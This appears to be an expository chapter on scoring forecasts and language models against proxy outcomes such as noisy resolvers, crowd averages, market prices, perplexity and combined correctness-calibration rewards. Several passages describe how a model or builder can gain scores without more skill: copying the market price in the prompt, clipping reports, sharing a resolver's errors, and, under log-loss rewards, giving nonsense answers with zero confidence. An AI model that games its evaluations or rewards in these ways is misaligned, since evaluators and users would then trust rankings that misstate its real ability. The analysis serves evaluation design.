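WOMAC scores forecasts against other people's forecasts because a single outcome is a noisy guide to skill. Evaluators also need a stand-in when they can't observe the outcome, or can't observe it yet. A language model may have to judge from news reports whether an event happened, or a question may not resolve for ten years. A proxy outcome is any quantity that evaluators score forecasts against in place of the true outcome. A proper loss then gives the builder a reason to predict the proxy.

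The earlier proof needs only a change of letters. Let r be the probability that the evaluators will record a yes. The builder's expected loss from reporting q is

r × L(q, 1) + (1 − r) × L(q, 0)

and a strictly proper loss makes this lowest at q = r. The builder's belief about the event itself, p, matters only because it affects r.

Suppose the evaluators record the wrong answer with probability e, whatever the true answer is. Then

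r = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = (1 − 2e)p + e

and the best report lies closer to one half than the belief does. With e = 0.05, a builder who believes 0.70 should report 0.68, and a builder who believes 0.99 should report 0.941. The table compares two versions on an event with a probability of 0.99.

| Report | Log loss, true outcome | Log loss, recorded outcome | Brier loss, true outcome | Brier loss, recorded outcome |
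|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.281 | 0.0099 | 0.0579 |
| 0.94 | 0.089 | 0.224 | 0.0124 | 0.0555 |

The version that reports the true probability ranks second on both losses. Scoring more questions would only make the evaluators more confident in the wrong ranking.

### Errors in the recorded outcome

Under log loss, wrong answers mostly penalize honest forecasts of near-certain events. If 5% of the answers are wrong, an honest report of 0.90 has an expected log loss 0.008 higher than the best report, but for an honest report of 0.999 the difference is 0.151. A builder can avoid almost all of the larger increase by never reporting above 0.95 or below 0.05. If a fifth of the questions concern events this close to certain, clipping the reports lowers the average log loss by about 0.030, even though the builder knows no more about the events. This reduction is larger than version 2's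 gain over version 1 in the rain example.

Errors that mostly go one way can do more harm than the overall error rate suggests. An automated resolver that searches the news for evidence may miss real events more often than it invents false ones. Suppose it records a no for 8% of the events that happened and a yes for 1% of those that didn't. On days with a 0.70 chance of rain, it records rain with probability

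0.70 × 0.92 + 0.30 × 0.01 = 0.647

The resolver is right 94% of the time, but 0.647 is closer to version 1's report of 0.60 than to version 2's 0.70, and version 1 ranks first under both Brier loss and log loss. If errors were equally likely in both directions, the resolver would have to be wrong more than 12% of the time to put version 1 first.

Evaluators can also create apparent progress by improving their resolver between releases. If the resolver's error rate falls from 5% to 1%, the expected log loss of a version that reports 0.99 for the event in the table falls from 0.281 to 0.101, even though its forecasts haven't changed. To compare that version with a new one, the evaluators would have to score both on the same recorded answers.

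### When the ranking survives

A proxy can be wrong on individual questions and still rank the versions correctly, provided its errors average out. Let z be the proxy, which may now be any number between 0 and 1, and extend log loss to such numbers:

−z ln q − (1 − z) ln(1 − q)

For a fixed report, this is a straight line in z, so only the average of z affects the expected loss. Brier loss contains z², but the difference between two versions does not:

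(q₁ − z)² − (q₂ − z)² = q₁² − q₂² − 2z(q₁ − q₂)

Both losses therefore preserve the expected difference between two versions if the proxy's error averages zero for every pair of forecasts the versions make. An unbiased proxy whose errors are independent of the forecasts meets this condition.

In the rain example, the chance of rain is always 0.70. Suppose the proxy is 0.55 on half the days and 0.85 on the others. Version 1's Brier loss minus version 2's is −0.02 on the first kind of day and 0.04 on the second. The average is 0.01, the same as with real outcomes.

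The proxy does change the level of the Brier loss. Version 2's expected loss is 0.21 against real weather but only 0.0225 against this proxy, because the proxy never reaches 0 or 1. Evaluators who scored an old version on outcomes and a new one on a proxy could mistake this drop for a large improvement. The extended log loss doesn't have this problem, since its expected level stays at 0.611.

A yes-or-no label with the same error rates on every question can't be unbiased on all of them unless it is always right. An unbiased label must average 1 when an event is certain and 0 when it is impossible, so it can't be wrong in either case. A label that is equally likely to be wrong in each direction is unbiased only for events with a probability of one half. A random yes or no drawn with the event's true probability would be unbiased, but evaluators would need to know that probability to draw it.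 In practice, an unbiased proxy can therefore usually take intermediate values, as a good estimate of the probability does.

Financial forecasters face a similar problem when they forecast volatility, the variance of a day's return, which nobody can observe directly. They often use the squared return as a proxy. If the average return is zero, this is unbiased but very noisy. In 2011 Patton worked out which losses rank volatility forecasts in the same order whether evaluators use the true variance or any unbiased proxy. For a forecast h and a proxy z, the loss must have the form

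A(h) + B(z) + C(h) × (z − h)

where C is strictly decreasing and A is an antiderivative of C. The term B(z) is the same for both forecasts, so it cancels when evaluators subtract one loss from the other. What remains is a straight line in z, as with Brier loss.

The table shows the forecast with the lowest expected loss when returns are normally distributed with mean zero and a true variance of 1.

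| Loss, with the squared return as proxy | Best forecast |
|---|---|
| Squared error of the variance | 1 |
| QLIKE, ln h + z/h | 1 |
| Absolute error of the variance | 0.45 |
| Squared error of the standard deviation | 0.64 |
| Squared proportional error, (z/h − 1)² | 3 |

Only the first two losses have Patton's form. Under absolute error, the expected loss is 0.86 for a forecaster who says 0.5 and 0.97 for one who correctly says 1, because absolute error rewards forecasting the median of the proxy. The squared return is usually small and occasionally very large, so its median is far below its mean.

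A better proxy reduces the distortion. If evaluators add up the squared returns from the 78 five-minute intervals in a trading day, and those returns are independent and equally variable, the best forecast under absolute error rises to about 0.99 times the true variance. Yannick Hoga and Timo Dimitriadis later proved that an unbiased proxy leaves expected loss differences exactly unchanged only for losses under which the mean is the best forecast. They also found that even for those losses, a more precise proxy makes a statistical test more likely to detect a difference between two forecasts.

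### Errors shared with one version

An unbiased proxy can still favour one version if the two make the same mistakes. Write u for the proxy's error and v for a version's error, both measured from the true probability and both averaging zero. The version's expected squared distance from the proxy is

variance of v + variance of u − 2 × covariance of u and v

A positive covariance lowers the loss, so a version gains by being wrong in the same places as the proxy.

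Suppose the errors of the proxy and of two model versions all have a standard deviation of 0.10. Version A's errors are uncorrelated with the proxy's, while version B's have a correlation of 0.5 with them. The versions are equally accurate, but A's expected squared error against the proxy is 0.02 and B's is 0.01. B would still rank first if the standard deviation of its errors were 0.16.

The same thing can happen when a language model resolves the questions and a related model makes the forecasts. Suppose the resolver gets 2% of the questions wrong because it relies on false news reports, and one version has learned from the same reports. On those questions, this version gives the false answer a probability of 0.90 and a better-informed version gives it 0.10. If the two versions give the same probabilities on all the other questions, the misinformed version's average log loss is 0.044 lower,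 about twice the gap between versions 1 and 2.

Evaluators could miss this if they checked only the resolver's overall accuracy. The resolver is 98% accurate, but all its errors fall on questions where the versions disagree. Checking a sample of those questions by hand would tell the evaluators more about the ranking than checking a random sample of the same size.

### Scoring against an average forecast

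One possible proxy for the true probability is other forecasters' predictions. In *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) wanted scores that are available as soon as people make their forecasts. Their example is a question about whether humans will have travelled to Mars by 2030, and few forecasters would wait that long to be paid.

Their method has three steps:

1. Average all the forecasts on a question.
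2. Move the average away from one half, to get the proxy.
3. Score each forecaster by the squared distance between their forecast and the proxy.

Step 2 uses the formula

proxy = m^α / (m^α + (1 − m)^α)

where m is the average forecast. With α = 1 the proxy is just the average. The experiments used α = 2, a value that had worked well in earlier data. An average of 0.60 then becomes 0.69, and an average of 0.70 becomes 0.84.

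The second step allows for information that forecasters hold separately. Witkowski and colleagues illustrate this with a coin that lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, with both kinds equally likely. Two people each flip it once in private and then forecast the next flip. If both saw heads, each should forecast heads at 0.68, but anyone who knew about both flips would forecast 0.76, so α should be about 1.56. If both had watched the same flip land heads, the right forecast would be 0.68 and the average would need no adjustment. The best α therefore depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps, which evaluators usually have to estimate from past questions.

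Witkowski and colleagues prove that scoring a forecast by its squared distance from a proxy is strictly proper if and only if the proxy is unbiased, meaning that its average equals the true probability. The expected loss is the squared distance between the forecast and the proxy's average, plus the proxy's variance, which the forecast can't change. If the true chance of rain is 0.70 but a crowd's estimate averages 0.62, the forecast with the lowest expected loss is 0.62.

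They concede that any average of forecasts will be slightly biased in practice, but reply that a forecaster would have to know the bias to exploit it, which they think is perhaps unlikely. This is less reassuring if the same crowd serves as the proxy for many versions, because a builder could learn the direction of its errors from questions that have since resolved.

A second difficulty is that the forecasters determine the target. If everyone always reports 0.50, the proxy is 0.50, and nobody in a large crowd can gain by being the first to report something else. Witkowski and colleagues say the evidence is mixed on whether people settle on dishonest arrangements like this. Their experiment doesn't address the question, because they applied the proxy to forecasts that people had already made.

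The data came from the third year of the Good Judgment Project, which supplied geopolitical forecasts to the US intelligence community. After processing, the data contained 5,728 forecasts by 426 people on 98 questions. Witkowski and colleagues took the 210 pairs of forecasters who had answered at least 60 of the same questions. For each pair, they used the proxy to choose a winner on up to 30 questions, then checked the choice against real outcomes on 30 others.

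With 30 questions on each side, the two winners agreed 65% of the time. When the researchers used real outcomes for both sets, the winners agreed 71% of the time. Neither figure is the chance of picking the better forecaster, because the 30 questions used for checking can themselves pick the wrong one. If each set is right with probability c, independently of the other, they agree with probability

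c² + (1 − c)²

An agreement rate of 0.71 implies that c is 0.82, and the same reasoning gives 0.73 for the proxy. Witkowski and colleagues describe this as around 89% of the accuracy achieved with real outcomes. But a coin toss would be right half the time, so the proxy provides only about 72% of the improvement over guessing that real outcomes provide.

With four or fewer questions, the proxy did slightly better than real outcomes. On one question, an outcome of 0 or 1 always favours whoever was more extreme in the right direction, while the proxy is usually between the two. As the researchers added questions, the proxy improved more slowly, and its agreement rate seemed to be approaching a lower ceiling than that of real outcomes. They interpret this as a sign of bias, which more questions can't remove. Evaluators could reasonably use such a proxy for a quick first look at a new version,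 then switch to real outcomes as they arrive.

### Correcting for known error rates

If evaluators know how often their labels are wrong, they can change the loss instead of looking for an unbiased proxy. Liu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, adapt a technique that machine-learning researchers use to train models on noisy labels. Let a be the probability that the evaluators record a no when the true answer is yes, and let b be the probability that they record a yes when it is no. The corrected losses are

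if the record is yes: R(q, 1) = [(1 − b) L(q, 1) − a L(q, 0)] / (1 − a − b)

if the record is no: R(q, 0) = [(1 − a) L(q, 0) − b L(q, 1)] / (1 − a − b)

To check that this works, suppose the true answer is yes. The record is then yes with probability 1 − a and no with probability a, so the expected corrected loss is

(1 − a) R(q, 1) + a R(q, 0)

The terms in L(q, 0) are −(1 − a)a and +a(1 − a), which cancel. The multiplier of L(q, 1) is

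[(1 − a)(1 − b) − ab] / (1 − a − b) = 1

so the expected corrected loss is L(q, 1), exactly what the report would have cost with a perfect record. The same steps give L(q, 0) when the true answer is no. The formula fails only if a + b = 1, in which case the record contains no information about the truth.

The correction reverses the wrong ranking in the first table. With a = b = 0.05, the corrected log losses are:

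| Report | Record says yes | Record says no | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | −0.245 | 4.860 | 0.056 |
| 0.94 | −0.091 | 2.966 | 0.089 |

These expected values match the ones for true outcomes, so the honest version ranks first again. A corrected loss can be negative on a single question, even though ordinary log loss can't. Scoring against the record makes the honest version's losses too high on average, and the negative values offset that.

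The proof of honesty also requires that the builder's information help predict the recorded answer only by helping predict the true one. A builder who could tell which questions the resolver would get wrong would still gain by forecasting the resolver's answers to them rather than the true ones.

### The price of the correction

The corrected loss varies more from question to question. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* gives its variance for a fixed report as

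r(1 − r) / (1 − a − b)² × (L(q, 1) − L(q, 0))²

where r is again the probability of a recorded yes. With true outcomes, the variance would be p(1 − p) times the same squared term. The formula also applies to the paired difference between two versions, if L is replaced by that difference.

In the rain example, 5% errors in each direction make the variance 1.28 times as large as with perfect records. The evaluators would need about 880 days instead of 690 to have an 80% chance of detecting that version 2 is better. With 20% errors, they would need about 2,150 days. Errors increase the required sample size by a larger factor when events are near-certain. When the true probability is 0.99, the same test needs about 240 questions to tell the reports of 0.99 and 0.94 apart with perfect records, and about 1,640 with 5% errors.

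Evaluators also have to know the error rates. If they use the wrong values of a and b in the formula, the best report becomes

(r − b) / (1 − a − b)

The table shows the result when 5% of the records are wrong in each direction but the evaluators assume some other rate.

| Assumed error rate | Best report if the belief is 0.70 | Best report if the belief is 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (no correction) | 0.680 | 0.941 |
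| 3% | 0.691 | 0.969 |
| 5% | 0.700 | 0.990 |
| 8% | 0.714 | 1 |

Underestimating the error rate leaves some distortion, but every report in that row is still closer to the builder's belief than it would be without a correction. Overestimating the rate is riskier. With an assumed rate of 8%, the formula gives a value above 1 for any belief above about 0.967. Under log loss, a builder with such a belief can lower the expected corrected loss without limit by moving the report towards 1. Evaluators who use log loss should therefore clip the reports as well, and should perhaps choose an error rate at the low end of what they consider plausible.

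Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, give a general bound on the damage. If the estimated rates are within ε of the true ones, and ε is small enough, the corrected score is off by at most

12ε × (largest possible score) / [(1 − s)² (1 − a − b)²]

where s is the share of questions whose true answer is yes. The bound is loose. For Brier loss with s = 0.30, true error rates of 5% and estimates within one percentage point, it allows a shift of 0.30 per question, while the largest actual shift is about 0.013. Its main use is to show that estimation errors matter much more when the labels are poor.

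### Estimating the error rates from agreement

Evaluators can't measure the error rates directly without knowing the outcomes, so Liu and Chen estimate them from how often forecasters agree. To score one person's forecast on a question, the evaluators pick another forecaster at random and draw a yes or no, using that forecaster's reported probability of yes. They treat the draw as a noisy record of the outcome and apply the corrected loss.

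Suppose 30% of the questions have the true answer yes. A draw comes out yes 80% of the time on those questions and 10% of the time on the others. The evaluators know none of these three numbers, but they can see how often one, two or three draws from different forecasters on the same question are all yes:

one draw: 0.30 × 0.8 + 0.70 × 0.1 = 0.310

two draws: 0.30 × 0.8² + 0.70 × 0.1² = 0.199

three draws: 0.30 × 0.8³ + 0.70 × 0.1³ = 0.1543

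This gives three equations for the three unknowns. Eliminating the share of yes questions leaves x² − 0.9x + 0.08 = 0, whose solutions are 0.8 and 0.1. Liu and Chen prove that looking at four or more draws adds no information.

The evaluators still have to decide which solution belongs to the yes questions. Honest forecasters would produce the same frequencies on a set where 30% of the answers are yes as forecasters who all reported one minus their belief on a set where 70% are yes. To tell the two cases apart, the evaluators need to know whether more or less than half of the answers are yes, which is often easy to judge.

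With enough forecasters and questions and a suitable underlying loss, honest reporting is each forecaster's best strategy whatever the others do, as long as the others' reports contain some information. This guarantee is stronger than the averaged proxy's, but it requires strong assumptions. The questions must be independent and similar in kind, and each forecaster must use the same strategy on all of them. The forecasters' information must also be independent given the true answer. Liu, Wang and Chen say that no mechanism can guarantee honesty without outcomes if forecasters share side information that lets them coordinate.

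Shared mistakes bias the estimate because they make draws agree, just as accuracy does. Suppose that in the example everyone believes the same false rumour on 10% of the no questions, so every draw on those is yes, while every draw on the other no questions is no. A single draw is still yes 31% of the time, but two draws are now both yes 26.2% of the time, and three draws are all yes 22.4% of the time. The same equations then give a false-yes rate of about 0.5% instead of the true 10%, and a share of yes questions of 36% instead of the true 30%. The evaluators would wrongly conclude that their labels were excellent. Language models trained on much the same text are likely to violate the independence assumption in this way, and successive versions from one builder are even more likely to do so.

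### How the two repairs perform on real forecasts

Liu and Chen tested the method on 14 sets of human forecasts whose outcomes were known. Four came from the Good Judgment Project, three from a US government forecasting competition in 2018, and seven from MIT studies on topics such as state capitals and the prices of artworks. They calculated each person's score twice, once from real outcomes and once from other people's forecasts alone.

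Under both Brier loss and log loss, the correlation between the two scores was above 0.8 in 9 of the 14 datasets. With the extremised average of Witkowski and colleagues as the proxy, it was above 0.8 in at most 6. Ranking by the corrected scores also identified more of the truly best forecasters. Liu and Chen caution that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the other methods were designed with different goals.

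The corrected scores were less accurate for poor forecasters. A line fitted to corrected loss against true loss had a slope of about 0.8 and an intercept near zero, so a forecaster with a true Brier loss of 1.0 on the doubled scale, the average for random guesses of 0 and 1, would typically have had a corrected loss of about 0.8. This narrows the gap between good and bad forecasters but doesn't necessarily change their order.

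*Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (Wang, Liu and Chen, 2019) used five methods of scoring without outcomes, including both of these repairs, to choose which forecasters to average. For each question, it kept the top 10% of forecasters by score, or the top ten if that was more. Across 14 datasets, these averages were more accurate than the forecasts produced by four standard ways of combining forecasts, and the improvement did not differ significantly between the five scoring methods.

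Choosing ten forecasters to average is easier than ranking two versions. The average can still be accurate if a few of the choices are bad, but evaluators who deploy only the top-ranked version need the score to get one close comparison right. As in the Good Judgment experiment, the forecasters in these datasets were not trying to win under the proxy, so the results show how well the scores measure skill but not whether people would remain honest if they were.

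### Market prices as a stand-in

A market price is another ready-made proxy. Evaluators who want a quick ranking might score each version by its squared distance from the current price. A version that copies the price then has a loss of zero, the lowest possible. If the price is 0.62 and the true chance is 0.70, a version that correctly forecasts 0.70 has a loss of 0.0064 and ranks below the copier.

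Scoring against a later price is better. If traders use information well, next month's price will on average equal the event's true probability given what is known now, so it is an unbiased proxy. But a builder who knows something traders don't must also guess how quickly they will learn it. If the builder believes 0.70 and expects the price to move from 0.62 to an average of 0.66 by the scoring date, reporting 0.66 gives the best expected score. A builder who can trade in a thin market could also move the price towards their own forecasts.

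ForecastBench uses prices only to adjust for difficulty, and both the forecaster's loss and the market's depend on the real outcome. If the price is m and the true probability is p, the expected adjusted loss is

(q − p)² − (m − p)²

The second term doesn't depend on the report, so the honest report is still best. A forecaster who copies the price expects a score of zero. One who knows the true probability expects to beat the copier by the squared difference between the price and that probability, which is 0.0064 in the example above.

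Copying is therefore honest if the builder has no better estimate than the market's. It is also a strong strategy. By Dominus's count, 442 of the 527 forecasters with enough resolved market questions did significantly worse than the market price after correcting for the number of tests, and none did significantly better. Without the correction, the superforecasters and Cassi AI's system each did significantly better than the price, but chance alone would produce about two such results among the 90 or so entries that were not clearly worse than the market. Dominus argues that these two still deserve attention because other people had singled them out before the analysis.

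Much of a model's score can come from the price. ForecastBench runs its own models twice on the same questions, once with the price in the prompt and once without. Dominus found that they had a Brier Index of 51.5 without the price, barely better than always forecasting 0.5, and 68.1 with it. Copying the price scores 70.9, so a new version could gain almost three points over the old one just by doing that.

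A version could gain a little more by finding a fresher price. The price in the prompt is ten days old when forecasts are due, and the benchmark measures difficulty by the price on the due date. Over 3,175 questions, the older price had a Brier loss of 0.0843 and the newer one 0.0767. A model that looked up the current price would score about 1.3 index points higher than one that copied the one in the prompt. The Forecasting Research Institute told Dominus that it uses the due-date price because models on this leaderboard can have their own tools.

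Nobody can tell from the scores alone which models copy the market price. In one highly ranked anonymous entry, 67% of the forecasts were within half a percentage point of the market price. Dominus cautions that forecasts close to the price don't show how a model arrived at them, and that outside teams don't publish their prompts. The human forecasters also saw prices, and one superforecaster wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

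Dominus recommends that the leaderboard show the score of a forecaster who only copies the price, so that builders can see how much a new version adds to what was in its prompt. There is often little to add, because about half of the market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0 or 1. If the price is 0.03 and the true probability is 0.01, knowing the true probability lowers the expected loss by only 0.0004. A forecaster who knew the true probabilities would match the superforecasters' average lead of 0.0173 if the price were typically wrong by 13 percentage points, although the confidence interval includes anything from 4 to 19.

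## When log loss stands in for the quality that matters

A ranking can mislead its users even if the evaluators record every outcome correctly and the builder reports every probability honestly. People want to know when to cover their goods, which bets to place or which answers to trust, and they rarely want a low log loss for its own sake. Log loss is then a surrogate measure, a score that evaluators use in place of the quality people care about.

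Suppose a market trader can put up a cover for 20 dollars, and rain would do 100 dollars of damage to uncovered goods. The trader should put up the cover whenever the chance of rain is above 0.2. The earlier builder's model can issue only two different probabilities for three equally common kinds of day, which have chances of rain of 0.01, 0.11 and 0.25. The table shows how much each of the builder's options costs this trader and another trader whose cover costs only 5 dollars.

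| | Reports for the three kinds of day | Log loss | Daily cost, 20-dollar cover | Daily cost, 5-dollar cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge the two drier kinds | 0.06, 0.06, 0.25 | 0.339 | $10.67 | $5.00 |
| Merge the two wetter kinds | 0.01, 0.18, 0.18 | 0.333 | $12.33 | $3.67 |

The version that merges the wetter days has the lower log loss, but it never reports more than 0.18. The trader with the 20-dollar cover therefore never uses the cover, even on days when it would be worth the money, and is better off with the version that ranks second. The log-loss ranking is right for the trader with the 5-dollar cover. Brier loss reverses the ranking, so switching to it would help the first trader but give the second the wrong ranking.

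If cover cost everyone 20 dollars, evaluators could rank versions by what the trader would have paid. That score, like a count of wrong calls, is proper but not strictly proper, so a builder who believed 0.25 could report 0.95 without expecting a worse score.

### Log loss in place of classification error

Machine-learning engineers use the term "surrogate loss" in a narrower sense. A classifier's yes-or-no answers are judged by their error rate, but engineers usually fit the classifier by minimising a surrogate, such as log loss. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) explain in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* that minimising the number of errors directly is computationally intractable for many kinds of model. The error count doesn't change as a reported probability moves from 0.60 to 0.70, and it jumps when the probability crosses one half, so it gives a fitting procedure little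 information about how to adjust the model. Log loss changes smoothly, and in logistic regression it is also convex in the model's parameters, so standard algorithms can find its minimum efficiently.

Bartlett and colleagues ask what engineers give up by making this substitution. Call a version's error rate minus the lowest achievable one its excess error, and define excess log loss in the same way. Their theorem has the form

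ψ(excess error) ≤ excess log loss

where ψ is a function that depends on the surrogate. For log loss, their definition gives

ψ(θ) = ½ [(1 + θ) ln(1 + θ) + (1 − θ) ln(1 − θ)]

This is at least θ²/2, so the excess error is at most the square root of twice the excess log loss. If a builder drives the excess log loss to zero, the excess error also goes to zero.

In the rain example, the chance of rain is 0.70, so predicting rain is wrong 30% of the time and predicting dry weather is wrong 70% of the time, an excess error of 0.40. A version predicts dry weather only if it reports a probability of rain of 0.50 or less, and the best such report, 0.50, has an excess log loss of 0.082. A version therefore can't have the excess error without an excess log loss of at least 0.082.

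The theorem applies to any surrogate that Bartlett and colleagues call "classification-calibrated", meaning that a report on the wrong side of one half always has a higher expected loss than the best report on the right side. *Non-asymptotic Excess Risk Bounds for Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) restates the result that, for these surrogates, ψ approaches zero only if the excess error does.

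However, the theorem only sets an upper bound on each version's errors, and a version can be far below its bound. Evaluators therefore can't use the theorem to determine which of two imperfect versions makes fewer errors.

| Report when the chance of rain is 0.70 | Excess log loss | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0 | 30% |
| 0.49 | 0.090 | 70% |
| 0.95 | 0.324 | 30% |

The version that reports 0.49 has a much lower log loss than the version that reports 0.95, but makes more than twice as many errors. Bartlett and colleagues prove that no tighter bound of this form holds in general. The bound also shrinks slowly as excess log loss falls. To guarantee an error rate within one percentage point of the best possible, a builder needs an excess log loss of at most 0.00005. Evaluators usually can't measure the excess, because they don't know the true probabilities.

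A similar argument works for thresholds other than one half, and it is a good reason to use log loss when evaluators don't know who will use the forecasts. If rain would do 100 dollars of damage, a trader who relies on a version loses on average at most

100 × √(excess log loss / 2)

dollars a day compared with someone who knows the true probabilities, whatever the cover costs. The version that merges the wetter days has an excess log loss of 0.0113, so no trader can lose more than about 7.50 dollars a day by relying on it. The trader with the 20-dollar cover actually loses 1.67. A low excess log loss protects every trader to some extent, even though the ranking isn't right for all of them.

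### Forecasts and betting returns

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) compares a proper score with a practical use of forecasts. Its benchmark, Prophet Arena, takes events from the prediction market Kalshi and gives every language model the same news summaries and market prices. The results cover 1,367 events that resolved before 11 October 2025, about three quarters of them in sport. Yang and colleagues calculated each model's Brier loss and simulated a bettor who puts one dollar on every market, choosing yes if the model's probability is above the price and no otherwise.

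Among the 23 models, counting different reasoning settings as separate models, the rank correlation between return and Brier loss rankings was only about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.1 ranked first on return but ninth on Brier loss, and GPT-4o ranked second on return but fifteenth on Brier loss. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning ranked third on Brier loss but eighteenth on return. None of the models broke even, and the best returned 98 cents per dollar.

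Much of this disagreement could be due to chance. Judging by the 95% confidence intervals, chance could account for up to two thirds of the variation in returns between models, which would keep the correlation low even if the two measures agreed. The five models with the highest returns all have intervals of at least ±0.09, wider than those of most other models.

The measures can also disagree for a reason that more data wouldn't remove. Yang and colleagues give the example of an event with a probability of 0.60 and a market price of 0.50. A forecast of 0.45 has a lower expected loss than a forecast of 0.90, on both the Brier score (0.26 against 0.33) and log loss (0.718 against 0.984). But the forecast of 0.45 leads the bettor to buy no, which returns $0.80 per dollar on average, while 0.90 leads the bettor to buy yes, which returns $1.20. This bettor is in the same position as the trader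 with a cover, except that the threshold is the market price, which changes from one question to the next.

Returns also depend on where market prices are inaccurate. *How We Score & Rank LLMs in Prediction Markets* (Li, 2025) gives an example in which one model is much better at forecasting sport and another is slightly better at forecasting finance. The sports model has the lower Brier loss overall, but the finance model earns more if sports prices are already accurate and financial prices are not.

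Log loss is exactly the right measure for a more cautious bettor, who splits each dollar between yes and no in proportion to the model's probabilities. Yang and colleagues show that this is the best strategy for someone who wants to maximise the expected logarithm of their money. If the price of yes is m and the model reports q, the dollar becomes q/m if the event happens and (1 − q)/(1 − m) if it doesn't. The logarithm of that amount is

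log loss of the price − log loss of the model

so the model with the lowest log loss makes the bettor's money grow fastest. With a price of 0.60 in the rain example, version 1 leaves the money unchanged, and version 2 makes it grow by about 2.2% per bet.

Brier loss can mislead this bettor badly. Suppose the price is always 0.50. One forecaster always gives a probability of 0 or 1 and is wrong one time in a hundred, for a Brier loss of 0.01. Another gives two thirds on three quarters of the questions and 0 on the rest, and is perfectly calibrated, for a Brier loss of 0.17. Yang and colleagues use this pair to show that a forecaster with a worse Brier loss can be better for someone who dislikes risk. The bettor would lose everything at the first forecaster's first mistake, but would make money in the long run by following the second. Log loss ranks the two correctly, because the first forecaster's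 loss is infinite and the second's is 0.477.

### Language-model loss and performance on tasks

Developers of language models rarely know every way people will use a model, so they often judge versions by log loss on text held out of training. Many report it as perplexity, which is e raised to the average log loss per token. Perplexity and log loss rank versions identically when all versions are tested on the same text, split into the same tokens.

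The evidence for using log loss as a stand-in is strongest when the versions share their training data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with the same pretraining data and the same pretraining loss have the same capabilities. This held across changes in size, architecture, training settings and tokenizer. A developer who changes only the architecture can therefore learn a lot from log loss. But successive releases often use new data as well, and Lourie and colleagues say research on data probably needs different techniques.

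Lourie and colleagues also cite earlier work by Lourie in which as few as 39% of tasks improved reliably with scale. This is compatible with Mayilvahanan's finding, because two models with equal loss may be equally good at arithmetic even if nobody could have predicted their ability from smaller models.

Log loss is also less noisy than task scores. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) tested models with 153 million, 474 million and 1.5 billion parameters on eight tasks, measuring both accuracy and log loss (in bits per byte). Accuracy varied much more than validation loss, while log loss on the tasks usually followed smoother trends. Where the task results formed a clear curve, the best batch size (the amount of data a model processes before each update) was nearly the same as for validation loss. An evaluator with a small budget may therefore choose better with log loss than with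 a more relevant but noisier measure.

The link is weaker when developers alter models in different ways or use them for specialised work. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) examined financial language models that had been compressed by several methods to make them smaller and cheaper to run. Perplexity on Wikipedia text ranked the methods correctly for classification tasks but not for questions that require numerical answers. A method called GPTQ had better perplexity than one called AWQ but did worse on all the numerical tests. Another method, Wanda, preserved much of the models' ability to classify text while their numerical ability largely collapsed, and no single number could have shown both effects.

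*How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) reports a similar result in chemistry. Pretraining loss fell with larger models, more data or more computation, but performance varied substantially from task to task. The paper suggests testing candidate versions on a small sample from the task the developer cares about.

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) gives theoretical reasons for such failures. It proves that if a model from one class of Transformers (the design behind most language models) predicts some sequence accurately and confidently, there must be another sequence that it gets wrong despite very low perplexity. This can happen because perplexity depends on the average log loss per token. If 999 tokens have a log loss of 0.01 each and the one token that decides the answer has a loss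 of 5, the average is only 0.015.

They also show that perplexity doesn't always favour the more accurate model, because any rise in confidence has to come with a large enough rise in accuracy. Suppose the old version answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and always gives its answer a probability of 0.80, for a log loss of 0.500. A new version that answers 85% correctly but always gives its answer a probability of 0.98 has a worse log loss, 0.604. At that confidence, it would have to answer about 88% correctly to match the old version.

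In this example the evaluators could fix the ranking by recalibrating the new version. If it claimed 0.85 instead of 0.98, its log loss would be 0.423. Recalibration wouldn't help the compressed financial models if they had lost the ability to handle numbers altogether. When a more accurate version has a higher log loss, evaluators should therefore check whether its confidence is the only problem before they reject it.

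### Rewarding correct answers as well as honest confidence

If one score can't represent everything that users want, evaluators may try adding another goal to it. Developers who train language models to answer questions often reward a correct answer with 1 and a wrong one with 0, which gives the model no reason to admit uncertainty. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models to state both an answer and a confidence q that it is correct, and subtract a proper loss from the usual reward:

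reward = λ × (1 if correct, 0 if not) − L(q, correct or not)

The main experiments use Brier loss and a bonus, λ, of 1. For any given answer, the bonus doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so the best confidence is still the honest one. But the model also chooses which answer to give. If an answer has a probability p of being correct and the model states p honestly, the expected reward is λp minus the entropy of p. With λ = 1, this is

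p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) under log loss

p − p(1 − p) = p² under Brier loss

| Chance that the answer is correct | Expected reward, log loss | Expected reward, Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.27 | −0.313 | 0.073 |
| 0.50 | −0.193 | 0.250 |
| 0.70 | 0.089 | 0.490 |
| 0.90 | 0.575 | 0.810 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Brier loss always gives a higher score to an answer that is more likely to be correct. Log loss does not, because a certainly wrong answer given with zero confidence scores higher than any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being correct. A model that could be right 60% of the time therefore scores best by writing nonsense and reporting zero confidence in it.

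Damani and colleagues prove that a better answer always earns at least as much if and only if

L(p, 1) − L(p, 0) ≤ λ for every p

For Brier loss, the left side is 1 − 2p, which is never more than 1. For log loss, it is ln((1 − p)/p), which has no upper limit, so no bonus is large enough. A larger bonus still makes the problem much smaller. With λ = 5, nonsense scores better than an answer only if the answer has less than about a 1.8% chance of being correct. Developers could also restrict the stated confidence to between 0.01 and 0.99, and then a bonus of 4.6 would be enough.

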